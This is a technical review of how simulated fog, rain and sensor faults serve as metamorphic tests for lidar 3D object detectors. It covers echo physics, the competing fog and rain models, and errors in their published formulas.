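# Simulated Weather and Sensor Faults as Metamorphic Tests for Lidar Object Detectors

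## Lidar scans, 3D detectors and tests without labels

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Many self-driving cars carry a lidar sensor, and a program called a 3D object detector turns its measurements into a list of the cars, pedestrians and cyclists nearby. To train or score such a detector, people have to draw a box around every road user in thousands of recordings, and they have done this far more often for clear weather than for fog, rain or snow. Metamorphic testing can check a detector without labeled recordings of bad weather. A tester takes a clear recording, computes how fog or a sensor fault would have changed it, runs the detector on both versions and checks whether the detections agree.

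### How an echo becomes a point

A pulsed lidar fires a short flash of near-infrared light in a known direction and waits for the reflection. The light travels out and back, so the range is half the delay times the speed of light: R = cΔt/2. A reflection that arrives 200 nanoseconds after the flash comes from 30 metres away.

In a spinning lidar, a motor turns a stack of lasers, each pointing outwards at a fixed vertical angle. The direction of each measurement comes from the laser's vertical angle and the motor's rotation. These two angles and the range give the position of a point in space, and the points from one full turn form a point cloud, or scan. Each laser sweeps out one ring, or beam. The Velodyne HDL-64E, the sensor used for the popular KITTI driving dataset, has 64 beams. Velodyne (2022) puts the output of its 64-beam sensor at about 1.3 million points a second, or about 130,000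 points per scan at ten turns a second.

Each point also carries an intensity, a number for the strength of the echo, but its meaning differs between sensors. According to the *VLP-32C User Manual*, Velodyne calibrates this 32-beam model at the factory against reference targets, so that intensity depends on the surface and not on the distance. Ordinary diffuse surfaces get values from 0 to 100, and retroreflectors such as licence plates get values from 101 to 255. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) points out that the HDL-64E applies an internal gain that outsiders do not know. Computing a weakened echo from a recorded intensity therefore requires an assumption about how intensity relates to echo strength.

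The physics of the echo itself is simpler. Li and Ibanez-Guzman (2020), in *Lidar for Autonomous Driving*, give a power equation which, without its hardware constants, reads

P ∝ β · T / R²

Here β is the reflectance of the surface, which depends on the material and the angle at which the light strikes it, and T is the share of the light that gets through the air. In clear air T is close to 1, so received power is proportional to reflectance divided by range squared. The sensor therefore receives a sixteenth as much light from a patch of paint at 80 metres as from the same patch at 20 metres. Manufacturers cannot just raise the laser's power to compensate, because eye-safety rules cap it.

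Droplets and flakes in the air weaken the true echo by reducing T to exp(−2αR), where α, the attenuation coefficient, is the rate per metre at which the air removes light, and the factor 2 accounts for the trip out and back. They also scatter some light straight back to the sensor, and this backscatter can form an echo at a range where there is nothing solid.

A sensor setting determines whether a false echo ends up in the scan. A laser pulse widens as it travels, so one pulse can clip the edge of a near object and still hit a wall behind it, and the receiver detects two peaks. A peak that the sensor reports as a point is called a return. The VLP-32C can be set to report the strongest return, the last one, or both, but it separates two objects only if they are at least a metre apart. If no measurable echo arrives, it records a distance of zero and the scan has one point fewer.

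The choice of return mode matters in bad weather because the 1/R² factor favours anything close to the sensor, so a droplet a few metres away can return more light than a car. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, describe the result in strongest-return mode as scattered points near the sensor and matching gaps in the target. A false point often replaces a true one, because the sensor records the droplet instead of the car. Last-return mode helps, but Hahner and colleagues still found many spurious points in the last returns of an HDL-64E in real fog. These came mostly from beams that crossed open ground, with few from beams that soon met a hillside.

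### Why a distant car has few points

Even in perfectly clear air, a distant car returns few points. The lasers sit at fixed angles, so the gaps between neighbouring beams widen in proportion to distance. Velodyne lists a vertical spacing of 0.4° for its 64-beam sensor and a horizontal spacing between 0.08° and 0.35°. If the horizontal spacing is 0.2° and the back of a car is treated as a rectangle 1.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, about 11 beams cross it at 20 metres, with some 23 points along each, for roughly 250 points. At 80 metres the total is about 15. The number of points falls with the square of distance because the beams spread apart. Echo power also falls with the square of distance, but for a separate reason.

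Real lidars often concentrate their beams towards the road. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) mounted four lidars in turn beside a straight road and drove the same targets past each. With an 80-beam sensor of this type, 43 beams hit a car at 20 metres, 21 at 40 metres and 10 at 80 metres. With even spacing, the counts would have been 14, 7 and 4. The researchers treated 40 points as the minimum an annotator needs to place a box reliably. The 16-beam sensor returned that many points from a car only out to about 20 metres, while the 128-beam sensor did so beyond 80 metres. A bicycle at 20 metres returned about as many points as a car at 40 metres.

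Weather and sensor faults take points away from objects that may have had few to begin with. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection and Its Impacts* reports that, in a 2024 set of experiments, detection performance dropped noticeably after the removal of just two points.

### Four ways to read a point cloud

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a centre, length, width, height, heading angle, class (such as "car") and confidence score. Detectors differ mainly in how they organise the points before a neural network processes them.

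Pillar detectors divide the ground into small squares and treat everything above a square as one column, or pillar. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) used squares 16 centimetres across, and about 97% of the pillars were empty. A small network turns each point in a pillar into a list of features, and the pillar keeps the largest value of each feature. Together the pillars form something like an image seen from above, which an ordinary 2D image network can process quickly. In the paper's tests, it processed 62 scans a second.

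Voxel detectors also divide the height into cells. *SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) used cells 0.4 metres high and 0.2 metres on each side, and made the computationally heavy 3D network practical by skipping cells without points. Point-based detectors, such as *PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018), use no grid. *PointRCNN* sorts the raw points into foreground and background, proposes boxes from the foreground points, then refines each box in a second stage. Hybrid detectors, such as *PV-RCNN* (2020), combine cells and points. *PV-RCNN* proposes boxes from voxels, gathers the voxel features at a small set of keypoints with exact positions, and uses those to refine the boxes.

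A stray or missing point therefore affects each design differently. In a pillar detector, one stray point can set the maximum for the whole column, and in a voxel detector it can activate a cell that should be empty. This difference alone doesn't show which family suffers most. Contrary to what one might guess, *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues, 2026) found high-capacity voxel detectors more sensitive than pillar detectors to structured shifts of the points. Those shifts were attacks that an optimiser had tuned to do damage, so the result may not apply to fog.

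### Scoring with labels: IoU and AP

To score a detector, an evaluator first has to decide whether a predicted box matches a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume that two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. IoU drops quickly as boxes move apart. If a box 3.9 metres long moves forward by one metre, it shares 2.9 metres of length with the original, out of 4.9 metres covered, so the IoU is 0.59. That is a match if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. An evaluator can also compare the boxes as seen from above, using area instead of volume, which ignores errors in height.

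Average precision (AP) is calculated from these matches. At any confidence cut-off, precision is the share of the remaining detections that match a labelled object, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Lowering the cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. AP averages the precision over a fixed set of recall levels (Hahner and colleagues used 40) and runs from 0 to 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes.

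An AP value is hard to interpret without its settings. On KITTI, which sorts objects into easy, moderate and hard, Lang and colleagues reported an AP of 86.10 for cars of moderate difficulty when boxes were compared from above, and 74.99 for the same cars in 3D. AP is also computed over a whole dataset, so a drop of five points could come from missed cars, false detections, or boxes whose IoU fell just below the threshold.

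The detectors above are no longer the best available. Chandorkar and colleagues class PointPillars as a legacy model. It reached an mAP of 58.4 on the Waymo dataset, compared with 71.9 for the newer FocalFormer3D. However, in Chandorkar and colleagues' tests, the recent models were as vulnerable to attack as the old ones, despite their higher scores on clean data. Detectors also remain weak at long range, and *PALIN* (2026) lists sparse distant points among the main limits of lidar-only detectors.

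### Testing without the right answer

Calculating AP requires labels, and most recordings have none. Software testers call this the oracle problem. An oracle is a way to determine whether an output is correct, and for a scan of 130,000 points the only one may be a person who annotates the scan by hand, which takes a long time.

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs for related inputs are consistent, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either input. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 1.3 but does know that it equals the sine of π − 1.3. If a program that computes sines returns different numbers for the two, it has a bug. The rule that connects the two runs is called a metamorphic relation.

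For lidar, the rule might be that a car detected in a clear scan should still be detected after light simulated fog. Suppose the detector reports a car 30 metres ahead in the original recording, called the source scan. The tester sets α to 0.005 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 600 metres, and multiplies the strength of each echo from the car by exp(−2 × 0.005 × 30), or 0.74. The tester then checks for points that have become too weak to register. Kilic and colleagues estimate this cut-off from the sensor's maximum range. For a sensor that reaches 120 metres, it keeps every point on this car where the surface reflects more than about 8% of the light. The altered copy, called the follow-up scan, therefore still shows nearly all of the car. If the detector no longer reports it, the pair of outputs violates the rule, which the tester can determine without any labels.

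If α is 0.06 instead, a visibility of about 50 metres, the echo keeps less than 3% of its strength and the same rule deletes the whole car, except perhaps its reflectors. Reporting no car is then the best output a detector can give from its input, and the relation no longer holds. The strength of the transformation, called its severity, therefore determines whether a changed answer is a fault. The tester also needs a criterion for how much change to tolerate.

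The test has a second limitation, even in light fog. A violation means that the two outputs disagree, but either one could be wrong. If the detector mistook a bush for a car in the source scan and reported no car in the foggy scan, the foggy output is the correct one. A detector that misses a real car in both scans also passes the test.

Other relations do not involve weather. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes MetaLiDAR, a framework by Yang and colleagues that inserts, deletes or moves whole objects in a scan and checks that the detections change accordingly. It also describes a test in which Zhou and Sun added a few random points outside the area that mattered for driving and found that the perception software could then miss nearby obstacles. The same paper argues that metamorphic relations can drive testing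 even if they are incomplete or imperfect. That is reasonable when the aim is to find suspicious cases for an engineer to inspect, but more of a concern when the aim is to count failures, because every flaw in the relation affects the count.

### Three uses of the same fog

Much of what researchers know about simulated weather and sensor faults comes from uses other than metamorphic testing.

In a corruption benchmark, the evaluator applies the transformation to every scan in a labelled dataset, keeps the old labels and reports how far AP falls. Chandorkar and colleagues cite one by Dong and colleagues with 27 corruptions. Such a benchmark can be used to rank detectors, which a single violation of a metamorphic relation cannot. But the old labels may include cars that the simulated fog has erased from the scan, so part of the measured loss may be unavoidable for any detector.

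The other use is training augmentation, where engineers add transformed scans to the training data to try to make the detector more robust. Its benefit can be measured on real scans. Hahner and colleagues trained five detectors with simulated fog and tested them on 786 labelled scenes from real dense fog. PointPillars rose from an AP of 35.23 to 39.14 on moderate cars, and the other four improved as well. An earlier, cruder fog model, which they ran for comparison, raised PointPillars to 38.16, about three quarters of the gain. A transformation can evidently help training without closely matching real fog, so the improvement doesn't prove that the fog model is accurate. However, a test that counts a missed car as a detector error is valid only if the simulated fog is accurate at that car.

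The uses can also interfere with each other. Kilic and colleagues applied their weather model both to train detectors and to measure how much detectors degrade. Both experiments are sensible, but once a detector has trained on a particular fog model, passing a metamorphic test built on the same model mostly shows that the training worked and is much weaker evidence of how the detector will perform in real fog.

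## Fog: weakened echoes and false returns

*Influences of weather phenomena on automotive laser radar systems* (Rasshofer, Spies and Spies, 2011) describes a strong fog in which the most common droplet diameter is 20 micrometres and each cubic centimetre of air holds about 20 droplets. In this fog, a laser beam that widens by 3 milliradians passes more than a million droplets on its way to a car 30 metres away. With so many droplets, a simulation can treat the fog as a uniform medium instead of placing each one, and describe it by how much light it removes per metre and how much it scatters straight back.

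Hahner and colleagues built their fog model on this idea. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) still use it. For each recorded point, the model calculates what the sensor would have reported in fog. It starts from an equation by Rasshofer and colleagues, who needed it for a device that feeds artificial echoes to a lidar on a test bench.

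### From the outgoing pulse to the received signal

The equation gives the power that the receiver collects from range R after a single flash:

P_R(R) = C_A ∫ P_T(t) · H(R − ct/2) dt

P_T(t) is the power of the outgoing pulse at time t, H describes how strongly the scene reflects at each distance, and C_A is a constant for the hardware. The integral is needed because the front of the pulse has travelled further than the back, so at any moment the receiver collects light from a range of distances. The model is linear, so the echoes from a car and from the fog in front of it can be computed separately and added together.

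For the pulse, Rasshofer and colleagues use a smooth hump:

P_T(t) = P₀ sin²(πt / 2τ_H), for t between 0 and 2τ_H

P₀ is the peak power and τ_H is the width of the pulse at half its peak. Hahner and colleagues assumed a τ_H of 20 nanoseconds for the HDL-64E. The whole pulse then lasts 40 nanoseconds and spreads each echo over 6 metres of range. The sensor can still measure distance precisely because it times one feature of the echo, such as its rising edge.

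H is the product of two parts. One describes the air:

H_C(R) = ξ(R) · exp(−2αR) / R²

The exponential and 1/R² factors are the familiar losses. The new term, ξ, accounts for the laser and the receiver sitting side by side. Immediately in front of the sensor, the laser beam is outside the receiver's field of view, so ξ is 0. It rises to 1 further out, as the two come to overlap completely. Hahner and colleagues take the overlap to be complete within 2 metres, while Rasshofer and colleagues give a limit of 10 metres for most sensors. Manufacturers rarely publish the details of the overlap. The difference is irrelevant for a car at 30 metres, but it matters a lot for fog, because without ξ the 1/R² factor would make the fog touching the sensor infinitely bright.

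The other part, H_T, describes whatever reflects the light. A solid object is a "hard" target, which reflects from a single distance R₀:

H_T(R) = β₀ δ(R − R₀)

Here δ is a spike that is zero everywhere except at R₀, and β₀ is the object's reflectivity. For a matt surface that reflects a fraction Γ of the light, β₀ = Γ/π. In clear air α is 0, and the received signal is a copy of the outgoing pulse, shifted to R₀ and multiplied by C_A β₀ / R₀².

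Fog is a "soft" target, which reflects a little from every distance up to the object:

H_T(R) = β₀ δ(R − R₀) + β U(R₀ − R)

U is 1 in front of the object and 0 behind it. Here β is the backscattering coefficient, the share of light that a metre of fog sends straight back per unit of solid angle. In the earlier, simpler power equation, β was the surface reflectance.

Putting both targets into the first equation gives two terms. In the first, the spike picks out the loss at exactly R₀, so that

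P_hard(R) = exp(−2αR₀) · P_clear(R)

Fog weakens the true echo by a single factor without changing its shape or position. A simulator can therefore compute the weakened echo from a clear-weather recording without knowing the laser's power, the hardware constant or the car's colour, because the recording already includes their effects.

The fog term is less convenient. With r = R − ct/2, it is

P_soft(R) = C_A P₀ β ∫ sin²(πt / 2τ_H) · ξ(r) · exp(−2αr) / r² · U(R₀ − r) dt

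This integral has no closed-form solution, so Hahner and colleagues evaluate it numerically every 10 centimetres along the beam. The fog echo is weak at zero range, where ξ is 0, rises as the overlap and the pulse build up, and then falls quickly because of the 1/r² factor. With a 20-nanosecond pulse and an overlap that is complete within 2 metres, the echo peaks about 5 metres from the sensor.

### How much of the echo survives

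The table shows the share of the clear-weather echo that the factor exp(−2αR) leaves, for the five fog densities that Hahner and colleagues used.

| α (per metre) | MOR | Object at 10 m | Object at 30 m | Object at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| 0.03 | 100 m | 55% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 0.06 | 50 m | 30% | 2.7% | 0.07% |

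The meteorological optical range (MOR) is a standard measure of visibility. *FogDrive* defines it as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, which is ln(20)/α, or about 3/α. Lidar light travels the distance twice, so the echo from an object at half the MOR falls to 5% of its clear-air strength. When the visibility is 50 metres, a car at 30 metres keeps only 2.7% of its echo, even though a driver could still see it.

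### What the algorithm does to each point

As an example, a point on that car is 30 metres away and has a recorded intensity of 40, and α is set to 0.06. Hahner and colleagues' algorithm processes the point in four steps.

1. It multiplies the intensity by exp(−2αR₀). The weakened echo has an intensity of 40 × 0.027, or 1.1.
2. It works backwards from the recorded intensity i to the strength of the pulse, using C_A P₀ = i R₀² / β₀.
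3. It evaluates the fog integral along the beam up to the car, finds the maximum, and multiplies it by the pulse strength and β. This gives the intensity and the range of the fog echo.
4. It keeps the stronger of the two echoes. If the car wins, the point stays where it is with an intensity of 1.1. If the fog wins, the point slides along its beam to the range of the fog echo, about 5 metres from the sensor, and takes on the fog's intensity.

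The second step assumes that intensity is proportional to received power. That would be wrong for a sensor such as the VLP-32C, whose factory calibration already removes the effect of distance. The factor R₀² would then correct for distance a second time and make the fog too bright.

Dividing the two intensities shows where the fog wins:

i_soft / i_hard = (β / β₀) · R₀² · exp(2αR₀) · K

K, the maximum of the fog integral, is the same for every object more than a few metres past the fog peak, because fog further along the beam adds nothing to that peak. Within one scan, the ratio of the fog echo to the object's echo therefore depends only on the object's distance, and it rises steeply with distance. At α = 0.06, moving an object from 10 to 40 metres makes the fog echo nearly 600 times stronger relative to the object's echo.

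This explains why Hahner and colleagues saw many false points over open ground in real fog, but few in front of a hillside. The fog near the sensor returns equally strong echoes in both directions. A nearby hillside returns a much stronger echo than the fog, but a distant tree line does not. In the simulated scans, the false points form a similar half circle on the open side of the road.

The ratio also has a less realistic consequence, because the recorded intensity i cancels out. In real fog, a sensor should lose a black tyre well before the licence plate above it. In the simulation, both disappear at the same fog density because the algorithm uses a single β₀ for every surface. It therefore attributes a brighter point to a stronger laser pulse, which would also produce a stronger return from the fog.

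Each fog density therefore has one switching distance. All points nearer than this keep their positions and change only in intensity, while all points beyond it become clutter close to the sensor. This is useful for a metamorphic test. A detector that stops reporting a car inside the switching distance has missed a car whose shape was complete, whereas a car beyond that distance has no points left to detect.

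The algorithm also never deletes a point, because it has no noise floor below which an echo would be too weak to register. It cannot add points either, so a beam into open sky that produced no point in clear weather still produces none in the simulated fog, although a real sensor might well detect the fog itself.

### What the physics fixes and what Hahner and colleagues chose

The factor exp(−2αR₀) follows from the physics once α is set. The position of the fog peak follows from reasonable assumptions about the pulse shape and the overlap. The height of the peak relative to the object's echo is much less certain, and this relative height determines which points become false returns.

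It depends on the ratio β/β₀. Hahner and colleagues took β from Rasshofer and colleagues, who used β = 0.046/MOR when comparing their equation with fog echoes measured at visibilities between about 50 and 200 metres. Hahner and colleagues set β₀ by hand to 10⁻⁶/π for all points, so that the simulated intensities resembled those in real foggy scans. By the model's definition, β₀ = Γ/π, this value corresponds to a surface that reflects one millionth of the light. The darkest test plate that Rasshofer and colleagues used reflected 7%.

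Part of the gap may come from units. Integrating the spike δ over time should leave a factor of 2/c in the hard term, but the published formula omits it, so a constant tuned by eye would have to compensate. Either way, β₀ is an adjustable parameter that sets how far away an object must be before fog hides it, not a measured property of any car.

After simulating the physics of fog, Hahner and colleagues make two more adjustments. The first stretches the simulated intensities to fill the full scale from 0 to 255, because the HDL-64E's internal gain tends to do the same. This undoes some of the dimming. If the brightest remaining point had fallen to 30% of the scale, stretching would multiply every intensity by 3.3, and the car that kept 2.7% of its echo would end up at 9%.

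The other adjustment spreads out the false points, which would otherwise all lie on a circle around the sensor. The algorithm multiplies the range of each point by 2^p, where p is a random number between −1 and 1, so the points end up between roughly 2.5 and 10 metres away. The result looks more like fog, but the paper gives no measurement to support these distances.

Rasshofer and colleagues would probably have expected the simulation to be less accurate for the false points. Their equation predicted echoes from solid reference plates to within 10–20%, and they reported very good agreement in long-term fog tests. But they warned that, without calibration against real measurements, the model might have limited accuracy for soft targets such as fog and was better suited to solid ones. For realistic test signals, they recommended recording real fog and using the equation to scale the recordings.

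Later work gives more reasons for caution about the fog model. Its fog term counts only light that scatters once, but simulations in *Impact of Multi-Scattered LiDAR Returns in Fog* (2024) found that light scattered twice can dominate the signal when visibility is low. The model also applies the same fog to every beam. In *Fog-FWL*, Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026) released machine-made fog between a lidar and cars parked 10 to 20 metres away, and recorded the full received signal. In their hardest condition, the object was among the three strongest peaks for only 34.9% of the beams aimed at it. They made the fog patchy on purpose and used a laboratory sensor, so the figure doesn't carry over to an HDL-64E on a foggy road. It does show how much a dense patch can hide at a distance where uniform, moderate fog would leave most of the echo.

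### An earlier model from a fog chamber

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, had started from measurements. They placed plates of 90% reflectivity in a fog chamber, moved them away from the test vehicle until the lidar lost them, and fitted a rule for the greatest distance at which the sensor could still see a surface:

d_max = ln((I + g) / n) / (2α)

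I is the clear-weather intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, g is the sensor's gain and n is its noise floor. (The published formula has the fraction upside down, which would make the distance negative.) The values found for one version of the HDL-64E were g = 0.35 and n = 0.05. At α = 0.06, a point with an intensity of 0.9 can be detected out to 27 metres, and one with an intensity of 0.1 out to 18 metres. The maximum distance therefore depends on brightness, unlike in the later model.

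Kilic and colleagues object that the formula adds the gain to the signal, when an amplifier multiplies it. If I is set to 0, the formula implies that a surface that returns no light would still be visible at 16 metres. The formula may fit the bright plates in the chamber well enough, but it is hard to trust for dark cars.

Points beyond d_max either vanish at random or turn into false returns. Bijelic and colleagues place the false returns at ln(2)/α, the distance at which the fog has absorbed or scattered half of the outgoing light. This is 12 metres at α = 0.06 and 35 metres at α = 0.02. The false points therefore move farther from the sensor as the fog thins, whereas the 1/R² factor should keep them close to it at any density. Hahner and colleagues ran both models on the same scene at seven fog densities and found that the earlier model produced noticeable false returns only when the MOR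 was below about 25 metres, which did not match real measurements.

Unlike its successor, the chamber model adds a set of slow waves to α. These vary with direction and height and drift over time, so the simulated scan wobbles as scans in patchy fog do. The waves are a heuristic, but they at least let some beams pass through thicker fog than others.

The limited range of conditions in which the lidar model was validated is a bigger problem for testing. Bijelic and colleagues state that they validated it only in dense fog, with visibilities up to 50 metres, while visibility in light fog can reach 1,000 metres. A metamorphic relation such as "the car should still be detected" is most defensible in light fog, where the model has not been checked against measurements.

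### Fog without false returns

LISA, the weather model of Kilic and colleagues, has a separate fog variant that simulates no false returns. It computes the power received from each surface as ρ · exp(−2αR)/R², where ρ is the reflectivity, and deletes the point if this is less than the power from a surface of 90% reflectivity at the sensor's maximum range.

The points that survive become dimmer and also less precise, because a sensor finds it harder to time a weak echo. LISA moves each one by a random distance with a standard deviation of

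σ = ΔR / √(2 · SNR)

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise and ΔR is the range accuracy of the sensor, 9 centimetres in their experiments. An echo no stronger than the noise gets an error of about 6 centimetres, and one a hundred times stronger gets about 6 millimetres. Surfaces look slightly fuzzy as a result. Neither of the other two models includes this effect.

Kilic and colleagues leave out false returns because a single fog droplet is far too small to produce a stronger echo than a car. They acknowledge that a group of particles inside the pulse could do so together, and ignore this to keep the computation simple. But the false returns in real fog come from such groups, and the soft term in Hahner and colleagues' model is the sum of their echoes.

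The two models can therefore produce very different scans of the same distant car. Hahner and colleagues' model can turn the car's points into clutter near the sensor, while LISA can remove them and leave the air clear. A detector that handles missing points well but reports false objects in clutter would pass a test with LISA's fog and might fail one with Hahner and colleagues' fog. A test report that gives the visibility but not the fog model is incomplete.

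### Calculating the fog from its droplets

Hahner and colleagues' rule β = 0.046/MOR calculates backscatter from visibility alone, so it assumes that two fogs with the same visibility reflect equally. Real fogs differ in droplet size, which affects how they scatter light. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (Shinde, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) calculates the attenuation and backscatter coefficients from the distribution of droplet sizes and keeps the rest of the model.

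The calculation relies on Mie theory, the exact solution for light scattering from a sphere. For a droplet of diameter D, it gives an extinction efficiency Q_ext, which is the light the droplet removes from the beam divided by the light that falls on its cross-section. Adding up all droplet sizes gives

α = (π/8) ∫ D² · Q_ext(D) · N(D) dD

where N(D) describes how many droplets of each size the air contains. The formula for β is the same with a backscattering efficiency in place of Q_ext. For N(D), Shinde and colleagues used a gamma distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail of larger droplets, and took its settings from Rasshofer and colleagues' table. The commonest droplet radius is 10 micrometres in strong fog and 8 in moderate fog. For moderate fog they also tried a Junge distribution, which follows a power law.

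LISA uses the same table, but its formula for α begins with π/4 where the other two papers have π/8. As printed, the formula makes fog twice as dense for the same droplets, with an α of 0.058 per metre instead of 0.029 for strong fog, so "strong fog" may not mean the same density in different papers. The lower value is correct for the way these papers count droplets. With the higher value, a surface that reflects half the light would disappear at 23 metres instead of 34 under LISA's detection rule.

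Shinde and colleagues tested how much the choice of β matters by applying each version of the fog to KITTI, training PV-RCNN++ (a successor of the hybrid detector PV-RCNN) on the foggy data and testing it in the same kind of fog. The last column gives mAP over cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

| Fog | Source of β | α | β | mAP: easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Visibility rule | 0.0290 | 0.0011 | 90.78 / 84.76 / 81.92 |
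| Strong | Gamma distribution | 0.0290 | 0.0202 | 88.10 / 83.34 / 80.65 |
| Moderate | Visibility rule | 0.0187 | 0.0006 | 93.01 / 88.32 / 85.20 |
| Moderate | Gamma distribution | 0.0187 | 0.0129 | 92.50 / 87.66 / 84.77 |
| Moderate | Junge distribution | 0.0262 | 0.0191 | 91.11 / 84.69 / 81.85 |

In strong fog, β rose about 18-fold and mAP fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Scores for cars barely changed, and the medium-difficulty score rose from 90.64 to 91.17. The score for easy cyclists fell the most, from 91.18 to 86.49. In moderate fog, switching from the visibility rule to the gamma distribution lowered mAP by less than one point. Switching to the Junge distribution lowered it by 1.9 to 3.6 points, but also raised α by 40%, so the loss can't be due to backscatter alone.

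Shinde and colleagues conclude that the visibility rule misrepresents fog and that droplet sizes give a more realistic result. The general idea is sound, but their numbers are doubtful. An α of 0.029 corresponds to an MOR of about 103 metres, but they applied the visibility rule with an MOR of 40 metres, so they compared two different fog conditions.

The calculated β also looks far too high. A medium that scattered light equally in all directions would have a β of α/4π, or 0.0023 in strong fog. Fog droplets scatter most light forwards, so the true value should be lower, but the calculated one is almost nine times higher. The discrepancy is probably due to a difference in conventions, since many optics programs report backscatter multiplied by 4π. Dividing 0.0202 by 4π gives 0.0016, which is not far from the 0.0011 given by the visibility rule. If so, much of the extra clutter in the simulated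 scans comes from the missing division by 4π.

The detector had trained for 200 epochs on each version of the fog before being tested on it, so it could have learned to ignore the clutter. The small changes in score, even if accurate, therefore don't show that backscatter is harmless. Metamorphic tests more often use a detector trained only on clear weather, which has had no chance to learn this. Measuring how sensitive such a detector's results are to β would require varying only the backscatter, with α held fixed and no retraining.

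## Rain: random drops in the beam

In rain of 10 millimetres an hour, a laser beam passes about 180 drops on its way to a car 30 metres away, compared with more than a million droplets in strong fog. Raindrops are much larger than fog droplets, and one close to the sensor can return more light than a distant car. A simulation therefore can't treat rain only as a uniform medium and has to place at least some of the drops individually.

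LISA, by Kilic and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It averages over all drops to calculate how much light the rain removes. It then places the drops wider than 50 micrometres at random in each beam and keeps the strongest echo, whether that comes from a drop or the target.

### How much light the rain removes

The calculation starts from the sizes of the drops. LISA uses the Marshall–Palmer distribution, a standard formula in which small drops are common and large ones exponentially rarer:

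N(D) = 8000 · exp(−ΛD), with Λ = 4.1 · rate^(−0.21)

N(D) is the number of drops per cubic metre per millimetre of drop diameter D, and the rain rate is in millimetres per hour. At 10 mm/h, Λ is 2.53 per millimetre and the average drop is about 0.4 millimetres wide.

As with fog, Mie theory gives the light that a drop of each size removes, and adding up all sizes gives the attenuation coefficient α. The factor π/4 in LISA's formula, which made its fog twice as dense as it should be, is correct for rain because the Marshall–Palmer formula counts drops by diameter. Kilic and colleagues compared the result with a simpler formula from 1985:

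α = 1.45 · rate^0.64 decibels per kilometre

They cite this formula as accurate to within 25% of measured values. At 10 mm/h it gives 6.3 decibels per kilometre, and dividing by 4,343 converts this to an α of 0.00146 per metre. The echo from a surface 50 metres away keeps exp(−2 × 0.00146 × 50), or 86%, of its strength. If the formula is off by up to 25%, the share is between 83% and 90%.

Attenuation alone is therefore mild. This rain has the same α as a fog with a visibility of about 2 kilometres, far thinner than any of the fogs in Hahner and colleagues' tests. Even at 35 mm/h, the rate in one of Kilic and colleagues' example scenes, 72% of the echo from 50 metres remains.

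### A contest between the target and 820 drops

For each recorded point, LISA treats the beam as a cone that ends at the target. With a divergence Θ of 3 milliradians, the beam is 15 centimetres wide at 50 metres, and the cone has a volume of

V = (π/3) · R · (RΘ/2)² = 0.29 cubic metres

At 10 mm/h, a cubic metre contains about 2,800 drops wider than 50 micrometres, so the beam contains about 820. The algorithm gives each of them a random distance, a random diameter and a reflectivity. The reflectivity comes from the Fresnel equation, which for light hitting water head-on gives about 2%. The power of a drop's echo is

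P_drop = ρ_drop · exp(−2αR_drop) / R_drop² · (D / D_beam)²

where D_beam is the width of the beam at the drop. The last factor is the share of the beam that the drop covers, with a maximum of 1. LISA takes the drop with the strongest echo and compares it with the echo from the target, P₀ = ρ · exp(−2αR) / R². It also compares both with the detection limit from LISA's fog, P_min = 0.9 / R_max², where R_max is the sensor's maximum range. The point then has one of three outcomes.

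| Outcome | Condition | New range | New intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | P₀ and P_drop are both below P_min | 0 | 0 |
| Replaced by a drop | P_drop is greater than P₀ | R_drop | ρ_drop · exp(−2αR_drop) · (D / D_beam)² |
| Kept | Neither of the above | R plus random noise | ρ · exp(−2αR) |

The noise follows the same formula as in LISA's fog.

Suppose the target is a surface at 50 metres that reflects half the light. Almost none of the 820 drops affect the result. A drop's echo falls with the fourth power of its distance, because the returning light spreads out and the drop covers a smaller share of the widening beam. A 1-millimetre drop at 1.5 metres covers 5% of the beam and returns about 0.1% of the light. But it is 33 times closer than the target, which makes its echo about 1,100 times stronger for the same fraction of light returned. Its echo is therefore stronger than that of even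 a perfectly white wall at 50 metres. Beyond 1.9 metres, the same drop's echo is weaker than that of the half-reflecting surface.

Only about one beam in twenty contains a drop within 2 metres of the sensor. Summed over all drop sizes, the chance that a drop replaces the target is 1–2% per beam. In a scan of 130,000 points, even 1% is 1,300 false points, most of them within a few metres of the car.

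These numbers also help justify ignoring the combined echo of several particles, as LISA does. That simplification fails in fog, but in rain a beam rarely contains even one drop close enough to matter, so it should introduce little error. The reflectivity of 2% is harder to justify. Kilic and colleagues base it on large absorbing particles, but water absorbs very little light at their wavelength of 905 nanometres, so some light also enters the drop and reflects from its far side.

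### Two problems for anyone implementing LISA

The paper gives the distance of a random drop as

R_drop = R · r^(−1/3)

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. Raising such a number to a negative power gives a result of at least 1, so this formula puts every drop behind the target. The exponent should be +1/3. Drops then become more common in proportion to the square of the distance, as the widening of the beam requires and as the text of the paper describes. Half of them lie in the last fifth of the beam.

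It is almost certainly a typing error, since the scans in the paper show scattered points near the sensor. But anyone who copied the formula would get simulated rain with no false points. At 50 metres, even a 6-millimetre drop covers less than 0.2% of the beam and returns about 0.003% of the light, so practically any surface would return a stronger signal.

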